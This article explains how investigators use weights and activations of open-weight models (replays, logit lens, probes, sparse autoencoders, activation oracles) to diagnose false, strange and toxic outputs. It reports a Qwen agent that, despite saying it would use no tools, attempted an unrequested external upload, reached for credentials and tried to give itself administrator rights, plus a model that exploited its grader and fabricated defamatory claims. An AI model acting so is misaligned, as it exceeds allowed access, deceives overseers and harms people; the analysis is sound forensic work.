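# Explaining false, strange and toxic outputs by inspecting the weights and activations of open-weight models

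## What a failure output is, what weights and activations are, and what would explain one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and the training sets billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which then stay the same whatever a user types. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the running model, while others publish them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a published model, record the numbers it computes on the way to an answer (its activations), and alter those numbers to see whether the answer changes. Researchers do this to work out why a model produced a particular failure output, which is text it should not have produced or, where the model controls other software, an action it should not have taken.

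### False, strange and toxic outputs

In October 2025 the US senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google about Gemma, a model whose weights Google publishes. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma produced a false accusation set during a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate, with links to news articles in support. The campaign actually took place in 1998. The links led to error pages or unrelated stories, and invented citations like these are a typical false output.

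Strange outputs are harder to define but easy to recognise. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes how ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, responded when users asked whether a seahorse emoji exists. There isn't one, but ChatGPT produced horses, unicorns and sea creatures one after another, retracting each, before it arrived at the right answer.

The toxic example comes from Yuanbao, a chatbot that the Chinese company Tencent builds into its WeChat app. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that a user who asked for help with code received the reply "Get lost" and a remark that the request was "dumb". The user said their messages contained nothing offensive.

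These kinds overlap. Gemma's answer was both false and defamatory. ChatGPT's answer was strange, and it was also false while it claimed that the emoji existed. Abuse in reply to a debugging request is surely strange as well as toxic.

The label "false" needs more care than the other two because researchers use the usual term for false outputs, "hallucination", in several senses. The benchmark paper *HalluWorld* (2026) notes that the field has no single stable definition and often uses the term for both errors about the world and contradictions of a supplied document. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a passage in the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for the address replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. That reply would count as an error in a test of summarization but not in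 a test of general knowledge.

Their remedy is to require the evaluator to specify a "reference world model", which is an account of what is true (a document, a database, the real world), and a policy for conflicts between sources. An output $y$ then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false under that account and policy. The paper's title and abstract refer to inaccurate internal world modelling, but the formal test compares claims with the reference and does not mention the model's internals.

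Inspecting a model's weights and activations cannot by itself establish that an output is false, because that also depends on facts outside the model. Suppose someone asks a model that finished training in 2022 who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and it answers Haruki Murakami. The answer is false because the prize went to Jon Fosse. If the Swedish Academy had chosen Murakami, the same weights and question would have produced the same activations, and the answer would have been true. Activations may well contain something correlated with falsehood, such as a sign that the model has little stored about the subject, but an investigator has to check the claim against the world first.

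### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the arithmetic they perform. If the prompt is "The 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature went to", software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's prediction for the next word comes from the position of the last token, "to", so that is the token to trace.

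The model has a table, the embedding matrix, with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and it looks up the row for "to". In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each row has 4,096 numbers. The vector for "to" is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running total to which each of the model's 32 layers adds its output.

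Each layer adds twice. The first addition comes from attention. An attention head compares the vector at "to" with the vectors at the same and all earlier positions, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and uses the proportions to mix information from those positions into the current one. This is how anything about "Nobel" or "2023" reaches the last token. The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), which works on one position at a time. In symbols, with $x$ for the vector entering a layer,

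$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x \text{ and earlier positions}), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

(Both parts work on a rescaled copy of the vector, a detail that the formula omits.)

The MLP illustrates the difference between weights and activations. Its output is a sum over neurons, $\sum_u n_u w_u$. The vector $w_u$ consists of weights for neuron $u$ that were set in training and are stored in the downloaded file. The number $n_u$ is an activation, which the model computes from the input during each run. One can think of a neuron as a pattern detector. When its pattern is present, $n_u$ is large and the layer adds a lot of $w_u$ to the stream.

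After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector at "to" into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, giving token $k$ the probability $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_k$ is its logit. A program then picks a token, often by a random draw from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

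| Stage | Weights (the same for every input) | Activations (new for every input) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | One row of numbers per vocabulary token | The starting vector at each position |
| Residual stream | None | The running vector after each layer |
| Attention | Matrices for comparing positions and moving information | The proportions; each head's output |
| MLP | An input matrix and an output matrix | The neuron activations |
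| Final scores | The unembedding matrix | The logits and probabilities |
| Sampling | None | None: a choice under settings that the operator controls |

The proportions inside an attention head are activations because they change with every input, even though researchers call them "attention weights".

This design helps explain failures in two ways. First, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components in different layers and positions communicate, so an investigator can look there for anything an early layer contributed to a bad answer. Second, the final vector is a sum, and the logits are too if the last rescaling is treated as fixed. An investigator can therefore calculate how much each head and each MLP added directly to the score of the wrong word. This calculation misses indirect effects, where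 an early component changes what a later one computes.

Someone who knows where in a model to look still has to work out what the numbers there mean. For a 20-token prompt in a model of Gaperon's size, the residual stream contains about 2.6 million unlabeled numbers, counted across all layers. Interpreting them takes separate methods, which have their own errors.

Because words are sampled, the same bad output can also come from two kinds of failure. The model may have given the bad word a high probability, or it may have given it a tiny one and the word was drawn by chance. Tencent called Yuanbao's insults a "low-probability anomaly", which suggests the second kind. A service with tens of millions of daily users would see a one-in-a-million event most days, so a single insult could have happened this way. But the user reported two insults within two hours, and two independent draws at those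 odds in one session are very unlikely. Something in the conversation had probably raised the probability. It could have been the first insult, which would have become part of the text the model was continuing if it was still in the chat history.

### Four meanings of "why did it say that?"

In the simplest sense, explaining an output means identifying which words in the prompt triggered it. An investigator can delete or replace a token and measure how much the probability of the bad output changes. Ferrando and colleagues describe a family of such methods, the crudest of which require only a way to rerun the model.

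In a second sense, explaining the output means finding which heads, neurons and directions in the residual stream raised the logits of the wrong tokens, given those words. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes older work, which mostly tried to explain why a model made one particular decision, from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model solves a general class of problems. The paper defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of mechanisms to predict behaviour or reach some other practical goal. By this demanding standard, a list of the neurons active during the Gemma answer explains rather little if it doesn't help predict for which other names Gemma would invent an accusation.

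One can also ask which training documents, or which later stage of training, produced the mechanism, and whether someone intended the output. That person might be a developer, an outsider who planted text in the training data, or an employee typing replies by hand.

In public disputes, people mix these together. Blackburn asked Google whether the accusation came from training data, from fine-tuning (later training on a narrower set of examples) or from how the model was run, and in the same letter raised the possibility that the bias was intentional. According to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2025), in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, Google replied that such hallucinations are unavoidable in all large language models. That reply classifies the output but doesn't explain why this question led to this story. Google also stated, as Nusca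 (2025) reports in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*, that it had not built Gemma for factual questions, which is a point about proper use. Blackburn responded that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, does not fabricate anything when given the same question. This is decent evidence that the failure was avoidable, but it doesn't identify the cause, since the two products may differ in their weights, their training and the filters around them.

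TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) reports that Tencent called the output a rare malfunction unrelated to user actions or human intervention, meaning that the user did not provoke it and no employee wrote it. The output cannot literally be unrelated to the user's actions, because every probability the model assigns depends on the text it has been given, including the user's messages. Tencent did not explain what happened inside the model or what in training made the output possible.

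Inspecting weights and activations is most useful for explaining the computation behind an output, and it also helps explain the prompt's role. It is much less useful for explaining the role of training, because the weights result from the training data but don't record it, and least useful for explaining intent.

### Open weights, fully open models and degrees of access

What the developer has published determines how many of these questions an outsider can attempt. A closed model such as GPT-5 runs on its owner's computers, and outsiders send text to it and receive text back through an API (application programming interface). An open-weight model comes as a file of weights that anyone can download and run. A fully open model also comes with a record of how it was trained. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one such release. It names Marin, Apertus and Olmo as fully open and contrasts them with models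 whose developers publish only final versions. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another full release, which includes saved copies of the model from every major training stage, the training code, the settings and the mixtures of data.

*Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their finished versions. For the open-weight Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the researchers had only those two versions. For three OLMo and Apertus models, they also had copies saved after each training stage in between, so they could follow the change stage by stage.

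Most people who download a model do not get its training data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The share going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Their figures cover image and speech models as well as language models, and the early downloads were largely of small text classifiers and similar tools. Part of the fall therefore reflects a change in what people download, but the figures are still a fair guide to what a downloader can expect. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the largest open-weight model, Qwen3.8, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. The strongest Olmo 3 model, which comes with its training data, has 32 billion. Someone who needs the training data will usually be studying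 a much smaller model.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can access. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. Grey-box access adds deployment records, such as logs, the operator's hidden instructions (the system prompt) and any documents the system retrieved, but not the model's internals. White-box access in this scheme means the weights plus the training data, the training settings and the pipeline that produced the model. The paper's standard example of a white-box investigator is the model's owner.

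A person who has downloaded Gemma does not have white-box access by that definition. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the three categories idealised and mention an investigator with "weights but not training data" as an ordinary mixed case. For the downloader, white-box access has to mean access to the internals alone, and this difference matters when reading their conclusions. In their invented example, an AI financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and the model's provider reaches a high-confidence finding by tracing the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. A downloader without those examples could not do this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that white-box techniques give indications rather than automatic proof, and nobody has yet tested their framework across a set of real investigations.

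Someone who downloads the weights may also lack the grey-box material. Yuanbao lets users choose between DeepSeek's R1, which has public weights, and Tencent's own Hunyuan, and neither The Star nor TechNode reports which model produced the insults. Even if it was R1, an outsider would not have the system prompt or sampling settings Tencent used.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how fast it disappears. Activations come first, since the hardware may overwrite them within a single request, and recovering them afterwards is "largely aspirational"; weights and training data last longest. They add that the most durable evidence often explains the most and is usually out of reach for the people harmed. With open weights, investigators have part of that evidence on their own disks, and they can recompute the activations by running the same weights on the same tokens, up to small numerical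 differences. They can do this even after the product is withdrawn. Google took Gemma off AI Studio, its site for developers, but copies of the weights stayed in circulation. Blackburn's office regarded this as a scandal, but it also means that anyone can still examine the model. Investigators cannot recompute the input, however, so the original activations are lost if nobody kept the exact text that the model received, including any hidden instructions.

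## Reproducing the output and finding the token where it goes wrong

Once investigators have the exact text that a model received, they run the model on it again to see whether the failure recurs. Sometimes it doesn't. In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own language models, described a failure it saw while testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cohere was running the model as an agent, so it could issue commands to a computer and read the results.

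The task, from a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's job, was to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, read the network settings, and issued a command to upload a short test string to a storage bucket (a named container for files) on Alibaba's cloud service in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere had cut the test machine off from the internet. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model had written in its reasoning just before the attempt that it would use no tools. Cohere ran the same prompt again and got a correct detection rule.

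### Recreating the run

To repeat a run fairly, an investigator has to hold these things fixed:

1. The checkpoint, which is one particular saved version of the weights. Developers sometimes replace files without changing the model's name.
2. The numerical precision, meaning how many bits the software uses for each number.
3. The chat template. This is the set of rules by which software turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens, with markers where each turn begins. With the wrong template, the model receives text unlike anything in its training, and that alone can produce strange outputs.
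4. The system prompt, including any descriptions of tools.
5. The tool outputs. An agent's fourth command depends on what the first three returned, so the investigator supplies the recorded results again.
6. The sampling settings.

Sampling settings strongly affect how often rare failures appear. Before the softmax, software divides every logit by a number $T$ called the temperature, so that token $k$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{z_k/T}$. Suppose that at $T = 1$ a bad token is 100,000 times less likely than the most likely token. At $T = 0.7$ it is $100{,}000^{1/0.7}$, or about 14 million, times less likely. At a temperature of zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the bad token never appears. People often test at zero because the results are more repeatable, but this misses any failure that starts with an unlikely token.

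Even with everything fixed, two runs may differ. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the sum, and a graphics processor may change the order when it handles a different batch of requests. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the texts diverge. Comparing how often a failure occurs over many runs is therefore better than expecting an identical transcript.

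After its announcement, Cohere released a transcript, a script for reproducing the result and the raw token IDs, which are the tokens' numbers in the model's vocabulary (Franzen, 2026, *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*). The IDs are useful because software can split the same text into tokens in more than one way, and the model computes different activations for each split.

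### Quantized and hosted copies

Many people who run large open-weight models use quantized copies, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory. The language-technology company Pangeanic lists 125 billion parameters in the main part of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 51 billion in a lookup table for short sequences of tokens and 4 billion for predicting several tokens ahead. At 16 bits each, they would take up 360 gigabytes. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) tried quantized copies of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes.

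Such copies can do ordinary work quite well, and Willison used them to draw pelicans riding bicycles. But if rounding raises the logit of a very unlikely token by 1 relative to the others, that token becomes about 2.7 times as likely, while a top token with a probability near 1 stays almost as likely as before. A quantized copy could therefore give the same everyday answers as the original but produce a one-in-100,000 failure several times more or less often.

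Alibaba sells hosted access to a version called Qwen3.8-Flash, which Pangeanic describes as based on the downloadable model but with built-in tools, production features and a default context limit of a million tokens. Any of these additions might cause a failure in the hosted version. Software on the downloader's own machine can also be at fault. The AI newsletter Interconnects expects other developers to have fixed their software's support for this unusual architecture by the time Qwen4 is released, which implies that some of it still has bugs. Before blaming the weights for a strange output, an investigator should try to reproduce it with the model developer's own code.

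### How many runs a rare failure needs

Cohere put the frequency of the upload behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000. If a failure has probability $p$ on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each run produces the output with probability $p$, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ runs, or about $3/p$ when $p$ is small. For $p = 1/100{,}000$, that is about 300,000 runs, which would take about two days at one minute per run with 100 running in parallel. With only 100,000 runs, the chance would be 63%.

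At this rate of one bad output per 100,000 runs, almost every rerun would be clean, so Cohere's single clean rerun provides almost no evidence. Even 300,000 clean runs would show only that the rate is probably below one in 100,000.

According to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), Cohere estimated that agents on a platform taking 10 million actions a week might attempt up to 100 of these uploads in that week. The estimate is 10 million divided by 100,000, and it assumes that customers' tasks resemble Cohere's tests. The rate of one in 100,000 is also rough. If it is based on a single event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times it. The rate also covers calls across all of Cohere's tests, so the rate for this one prompt could be much higher.

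### Forcing the opening words

Someone with the weights can study a rare failure without waiting for it to recur. They can run the whole recorded output through the model in one pass and read off the probability the model assigned to each token. Most tokens in a typical output are unsurprising, so one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 stands out and is a natural place to look for the error.

An unlikely token can be harmless, though, if it is only an unusual synonym. To check whether it mattered, the investigator cuts the recorded output after $t$ tokens, forces the model to begin its answer with that part, and samples a few hundred continuations. Let $f(t)$ be the share of continuations that end in the failure. Then $f(0)$ is the ordinary failure rate, with nothing forced, and $f(t)$ reaches 1 by the end of the recorded failure. If $f(t)$ jumps from nearly zero to one half when the investigator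 adds a particular token, the output went wrong at that token.

Forcing works on any open-weight model because the person running it controls the entire token sequence, including the part the model would normally write. A closed service may not accept a half-written answer. Forcing also produces pairs of runs that are identical up to one token, with one ending well and the other badly. These pairs are useful for testing what caused the difference by copying activations from one run into the other.

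It is easy to misread the results, because $f(t)$ leaves out how often the model would have reached that point unaided. The two are related by

$$P(\text{failure}) \geq P(\text{first } t \text{ tokens}) \times f(t).$$

The relation is an inequality because the model may also reach the same failure through other wordings. Suppose a model starts an unnecessary command in one run out of 50,000, then attempts an upload in half of those runs. Ordinarily, it attempts an upload by this route in one run out of 100,000. Someone who forces the start of the command will see attempted uploads in 50% of runs and may well report that rate as alarming.

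The forced words can also create a behaviour the model would never have begun, because they become part of the text it continues. If someone makes a polite chatbot begin its reply with "You are an idiot because", an insult will probably follow, but that is very weak evidence of how the chatbot treats its users.

Models sometimes recover from a bad start. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) took models that write out their reasoning before they answer and altered that reasoning partway through. The models mostly withstood the changes, although a change of style could affect them. So a high $f(t)$ is still informative, provided the investigator has something to compare it with. Useful comparisons include the same opening in a different model, the same opening after an unrelated task, and small changes to the opening that ought not to matter.

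### What the Qwen replays found

Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own recorded output and the start of a command, and sampled hundreds of completions. Constantin reports that in 23% to 36% of them the command went to an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials, though the test machine held none. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host (the server part of an address) on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

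The 92% is less worrying than it sounds, because a model that has learned the command's syntax will usually supply an address when there is an option for saving a download. The watchlist figure is more interesting. Assuming that both percentages refer to all completions, watchlisted hosts' share of the addresses doubled, from about one in eight before Cohere added the option to one in four afterwards. The rest of the 46-fold rise came from web addresses becoming 23 times as common. The doubling may be meaningful, but as Franzen notes, Cohere has not published the same measurement for any other model, so it is unclear whether the doubling is peculiar to Qwen.

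Three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point published its own replays in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). A backdoor here is a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model to appear under chosen conditions. Wes (2026) summarises the results in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. Check Point forced the model to begin with the recorded command, cut off just before the destination, and let it finish 64 times. The model named 52 different hosts, some of them invalid and some apparently on the local network.

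The 64 runs produced 52 different hosts, so no host can have appeared more than 13 times. If someone had trained the model to send data to one particular server in this situation, that server should have come up far more often. Cohere's own material also suggests that the model wasn't trained this way. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Cornelißen (2026) found hosts belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, as well as placeholders, among 64 addresses the model generated.

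Check Point also ran replays from an earlier point, where the model was checking which download tools the machine had. Swapping the order of two tools' names changed how often the model then wrote a network command using one of them. The order should not affect the task, so the percentages from these experiments, including Cohere's, probably depend on small details of the forced text.

Both of Check Point's experiments start after the model has begun a tool call. Wes stresses this limit, and Check Point acknowledges it. The experiments estimate $f(t)$ for a late $t$, but not the probability that the model gets that far. According to Cornelißen, Cohere's script also starts late, just before the web address, and it only continues the text without executing anything. Cohere maintains that the original attempt arose without such help, and nothing in the replays contradicts this.

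The replays may also start too late to find the error. Cornelißen cites a report by The Register that the model's reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. This reference and the statement that the model would use no tools suggest that the output went wrong well before the command, perhaps in the first lines of the reasoning. Measuring $f(t)$ from the start of the model's turn would test this.

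### Competing explanations of the upload

Several developers who responded to Cohere thought the model had simply been testing its rule, and one called the incident a "nothingburger". People who write detection rules often run a harmless version of the suspicious activity and check what appears in the logs. This explanation fits the first few commands fairly well, since someone testing a rule would want to know which tools were available. It fits the upload badly because, as Franzen points out, the task was to detect a download followed by the execution of a script, and the model tried to send a file out.

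Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, guessed that the behaviour was left over from training. Companies train agents on practice tasks in simulated computers, and if Alibaba's simulated computers stored files in Alibaba's cloud, the model would have learned commands containing such addresses. AsiaOne reports that Cohere could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or a remnant of training, such as uncleaned data from the training environments. The developer Eugene Cheah asked whether a future Cohere model that reproduced an address from Cohere's own training environment would deserve the same suspicion.

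A training remnant looks like the best explanation so far. It accounts for the wide spread of destinations and for how often Alibaba's appear among them. It also fits another of Cohere's tests. When the model was refused permission to create a temporary disk in memory, it tried to give itself administrator rights inside an isolated part of the system. That looks more like an agent trained to get past obstacles than anything to do with Beijing. But the replays cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger nobody has tried, or show what anyone at Alibaba intended.

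The bucket is weak evidence for or against a backdoor. When Franzen sent a request to its address after the announcement, Alibaba's service returned a message that no such bucket existed. The model may have generated the name of a bucket that never existed, or someone may have deleted the bucket. Cohere, which competes with Alibaba for customers, has not established who controlled it, if anyone did. Wes concludes that the evidence supports an unsafe upload attempt but does not prove a backdoor, which seems right. A company running this model as an agent has reason to block unapproved uploads whatever the cause.

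Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October, according to Cornelißen, and it appears not to have replied publicly since. No one seems to have published an examination of the model's activations either. The public evidence consists of one transcript and counts of what the model wrote when someone else supplied the beginning. Because the weights and token IDs are public, anyone with enough memory to run the model could recompute the residual stream at each recorded position and examine what changed between the sentence ruling out tools and the command that used one.

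## Reading the activations

Researchers have several ways to make the unlabelled vectors of the residual stream readable. Some work on any model straight away, while others need weeks of preparation or a lot of hardware, and any of them can give misleading results.

### The logit lens

The cheapest method reuses the model's own last step, which normally applies the unembedding matrix only to the final layer's vector. Vectors from earlier layers have the same number of entries, so an investigator can put any of them through that step and see which next tokens it favours. With $x$ for the vector and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, the logit lens computes

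$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(x)\big).$$

Here $\text{norm}(x)$ is the rescaling the model applies before its last step. In Llama-style models it divides $x$ by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a number learned in training. Skipping it distorts the result because a larger vector gives more extreme logits, as a lower temperature would.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Llama-2, Meta's family of open-weight models. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" (flower) and leaves the Chinese blank. The final layer correctly gives 花 the highest probability. Over hundreds of such prompts, the probabilities in the first half of the layers were close to uniform across 32,000 tokens. The probability of the English word rose sharply around the middle layer,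 and that of the Chinese word spiked only in the last five layers.

The model may work in English and translate at the end. Wendler and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the middle layers represent a fairly abstract concept of a flower that lies closer to the English token than to the Chinese one. The lens can't distinguish between the two because it outputs only tokens. It also gives a most probable token for any vector, even one that has nothing to do with the next word, so an investigator should check how high that probability is. And it can't represent a state like "the model has little stored about this person" unless some token happens to stand for it.

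A variant, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction at each layer to match its readings to the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because that training would have removed the intermediate English predictions they were looking for. For the same reason, if a model favoured the right answer in its middle layers but gave a false one, a tuned lens might show the false answer throughout.

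### Linear probes

For a property with no word of its own, such as whether a statement is true, researchers usually train a probe. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a sigmoid function that squeezes it between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

A sum of 2 becomes 0.88, and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. To build a truth probe, someone collects a few thousand statements labelled true or false, runs the model on each, saves the vector at the last token of one layer, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high for the true ones. The fitting is quick, so most of the work is in labelling the statements.

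A probe's score on its own training examples means very little. When vectors have 4,096 entries, a linear probe can almost always separate up to 4,097 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on fresh examples solves that problem, but it doesn't help if the fresh examples are skewed in the same way as the training examples. If most of the true statements are about famous people and most of the false ones are about obscure people, the probe may learn to detect fame and still score well on fresh statements with the same skew. It needs to score well on quite different kinds of statements before there is good reason to believe it detects truth.

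Even a probe that passes this test finds only a correlation, because later layers may not use the property it detects. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore describes probing as a way to rank candidate locations, which researchers then check by changing the activations. A truth probe also cannot check a claim against the world, so it would give the "Haruki Murakami" answer the same score no matter who had won the prize.

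### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to produce the list of properties itself. It consists of an encoder, which turns the vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $a$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. In one common form,

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}},$$

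where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, called a feature, and the corresponding entry of $a$ is the amount of that feature in $x$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i.$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most entries of $a$ to zero, so a person has only a few nonzero entries to interpret.

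An invented example with two numbers instead of thousands shows how the terms compete. Let $x = (3.2, 4.1)$, and let the SAE have three features:

- "politician", with direction $(1, 0)$
- "Tennessee", with direction $(0, 1)$
- "Tennessee politician", with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$

The SAE could reconstruct $x$ exactly with 3.2 of "politician" plus 4.1 of "Tennessee", or approximately with 5.2 of "Tennessee politician" alone, which gives $(3.12, 4.16)$, a squared error of 0.01. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the exact reconstruction has a loss of $0.1 \times 7.3 = 0.73$ and the approximate one has a loss of $0.01 + 0.52 = 0.53$, so training favours the single feature. If $\lambda = 0.001$, the losses are 0.0073 and 0.0152, so training favours the pair.

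So whether "Tennessee politician" counts as one concept or two depends partly on a setting a researcher chose. The single-feature description also omits a remainder of $(0.08, -0.06)$. If that remainder distinguished one Tennessee politician from another, an investigator looking into Gemma's accusation against Blackburn would have lost the information they needed.

An SAE's features come without names. A person or, more often, another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they have in common. The resulting label describes what activates the feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the output. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether adding the feature will change the model's behaviour.

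SAEs have disappointed in practical use. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that replacing a model's real vectors at a single layer with an SAE's reconstructions typically left the model predicting text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Later SAEs may lose less, but a small reconstruction error does not guarantee that an SAE has kept what the model needs to predict text well.

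SAEs can also miss whole concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave an AI auditor a model organism that exploited known flaws in the program that graded its answers. An SAE trained on general text had a feature for one of the model's odd habits, adding chocolate to recipes, but no clear feature for exploiting the grader. Access to the SAE did not reliably help the auditor identify this exploitation as the cause of the model's odd habits.

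### Activation oracles

An activation verbalizer describes a vector in sentences, without using a dictionary. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, the activation oracle, which is a language model that takes vectors from another model as input and answers questions about them.

The investigator writes a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder token (a question mark) for each vector, and a question such as whether the text has a positive tone. After the oracle's second layer, software changes the residual stream $h$ at each placeholder by adding the vector $v$ from the model under study:

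$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The fraction rescales $v$ to length 1, and multiplying by $\lVert h \rVert$ makes it as long as $h$, the vector already there. This lets one oracle handle vectors from any layer. The oracle therefore receives the direction of $v$ but not its length.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study and trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about a system prompt, such as one that tells a chatbot to act like a pirate. Others are yes/no questions about a text, including whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the point where the vectors came from. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

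An oracle's answers are easy to overrate because it can reconstruct the surrounding text from the vectors and then answer as any reader of that text would, which researchers call text inversion. To get around this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle vectors from a prompt containing only a person's name. When asked for details such as that person's favourite food, oracles for the open-weight models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The models under study answered such questions correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly, but scored near chance when the questions were rephrased as yes or no, so the vectors for the name may not have contained the facts.

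An oracle also gives an answer when it lacks the information to do so. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list hallucination and vagueness as the main complaints about existing oracles. They attribute part of the vagueness to the training questions, many of which asked for prompt details that the vectors probably did not contain. Their new training questions split a model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part using vectors from the first. These questions, together with vectors from several layers and some smaller changes, raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

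Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly helps show which answers are reliable. In one test, an oracle had to name a secret word that a model was hinting at, and it was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then drew ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. The oracle was right in 94.3% of those cases, but they made up only 19.4% of the total. This filter doesn't remove mistakes that the oracle makes consistently.

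Oracles built on Qwen also tend to answer "No" to everything. On one yes/no test this gave 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. But the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" still distinguished positive from negative cases, ranking a random positive case above a random negative one 83% of the time.

For a narrow question with plenty of labelled examples, a probe is probably a better choice than an oracle. Bauer and colleagues gave their oracles extra training on several such tasks, but the oracles never beat simple linear probes. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle could spot hallucinations from a single vector, but that prompting a model also worked well.

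### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for what a vector contains. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a method that does without one. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a vector $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
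2. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer that $h$ came from, reads only $z$ and produces a vector $\hat{h}$.

Both train to make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, on the assumption that a description from which one can rebuild the vector must contain much of its information. The loss is the average squared distance,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2.$$

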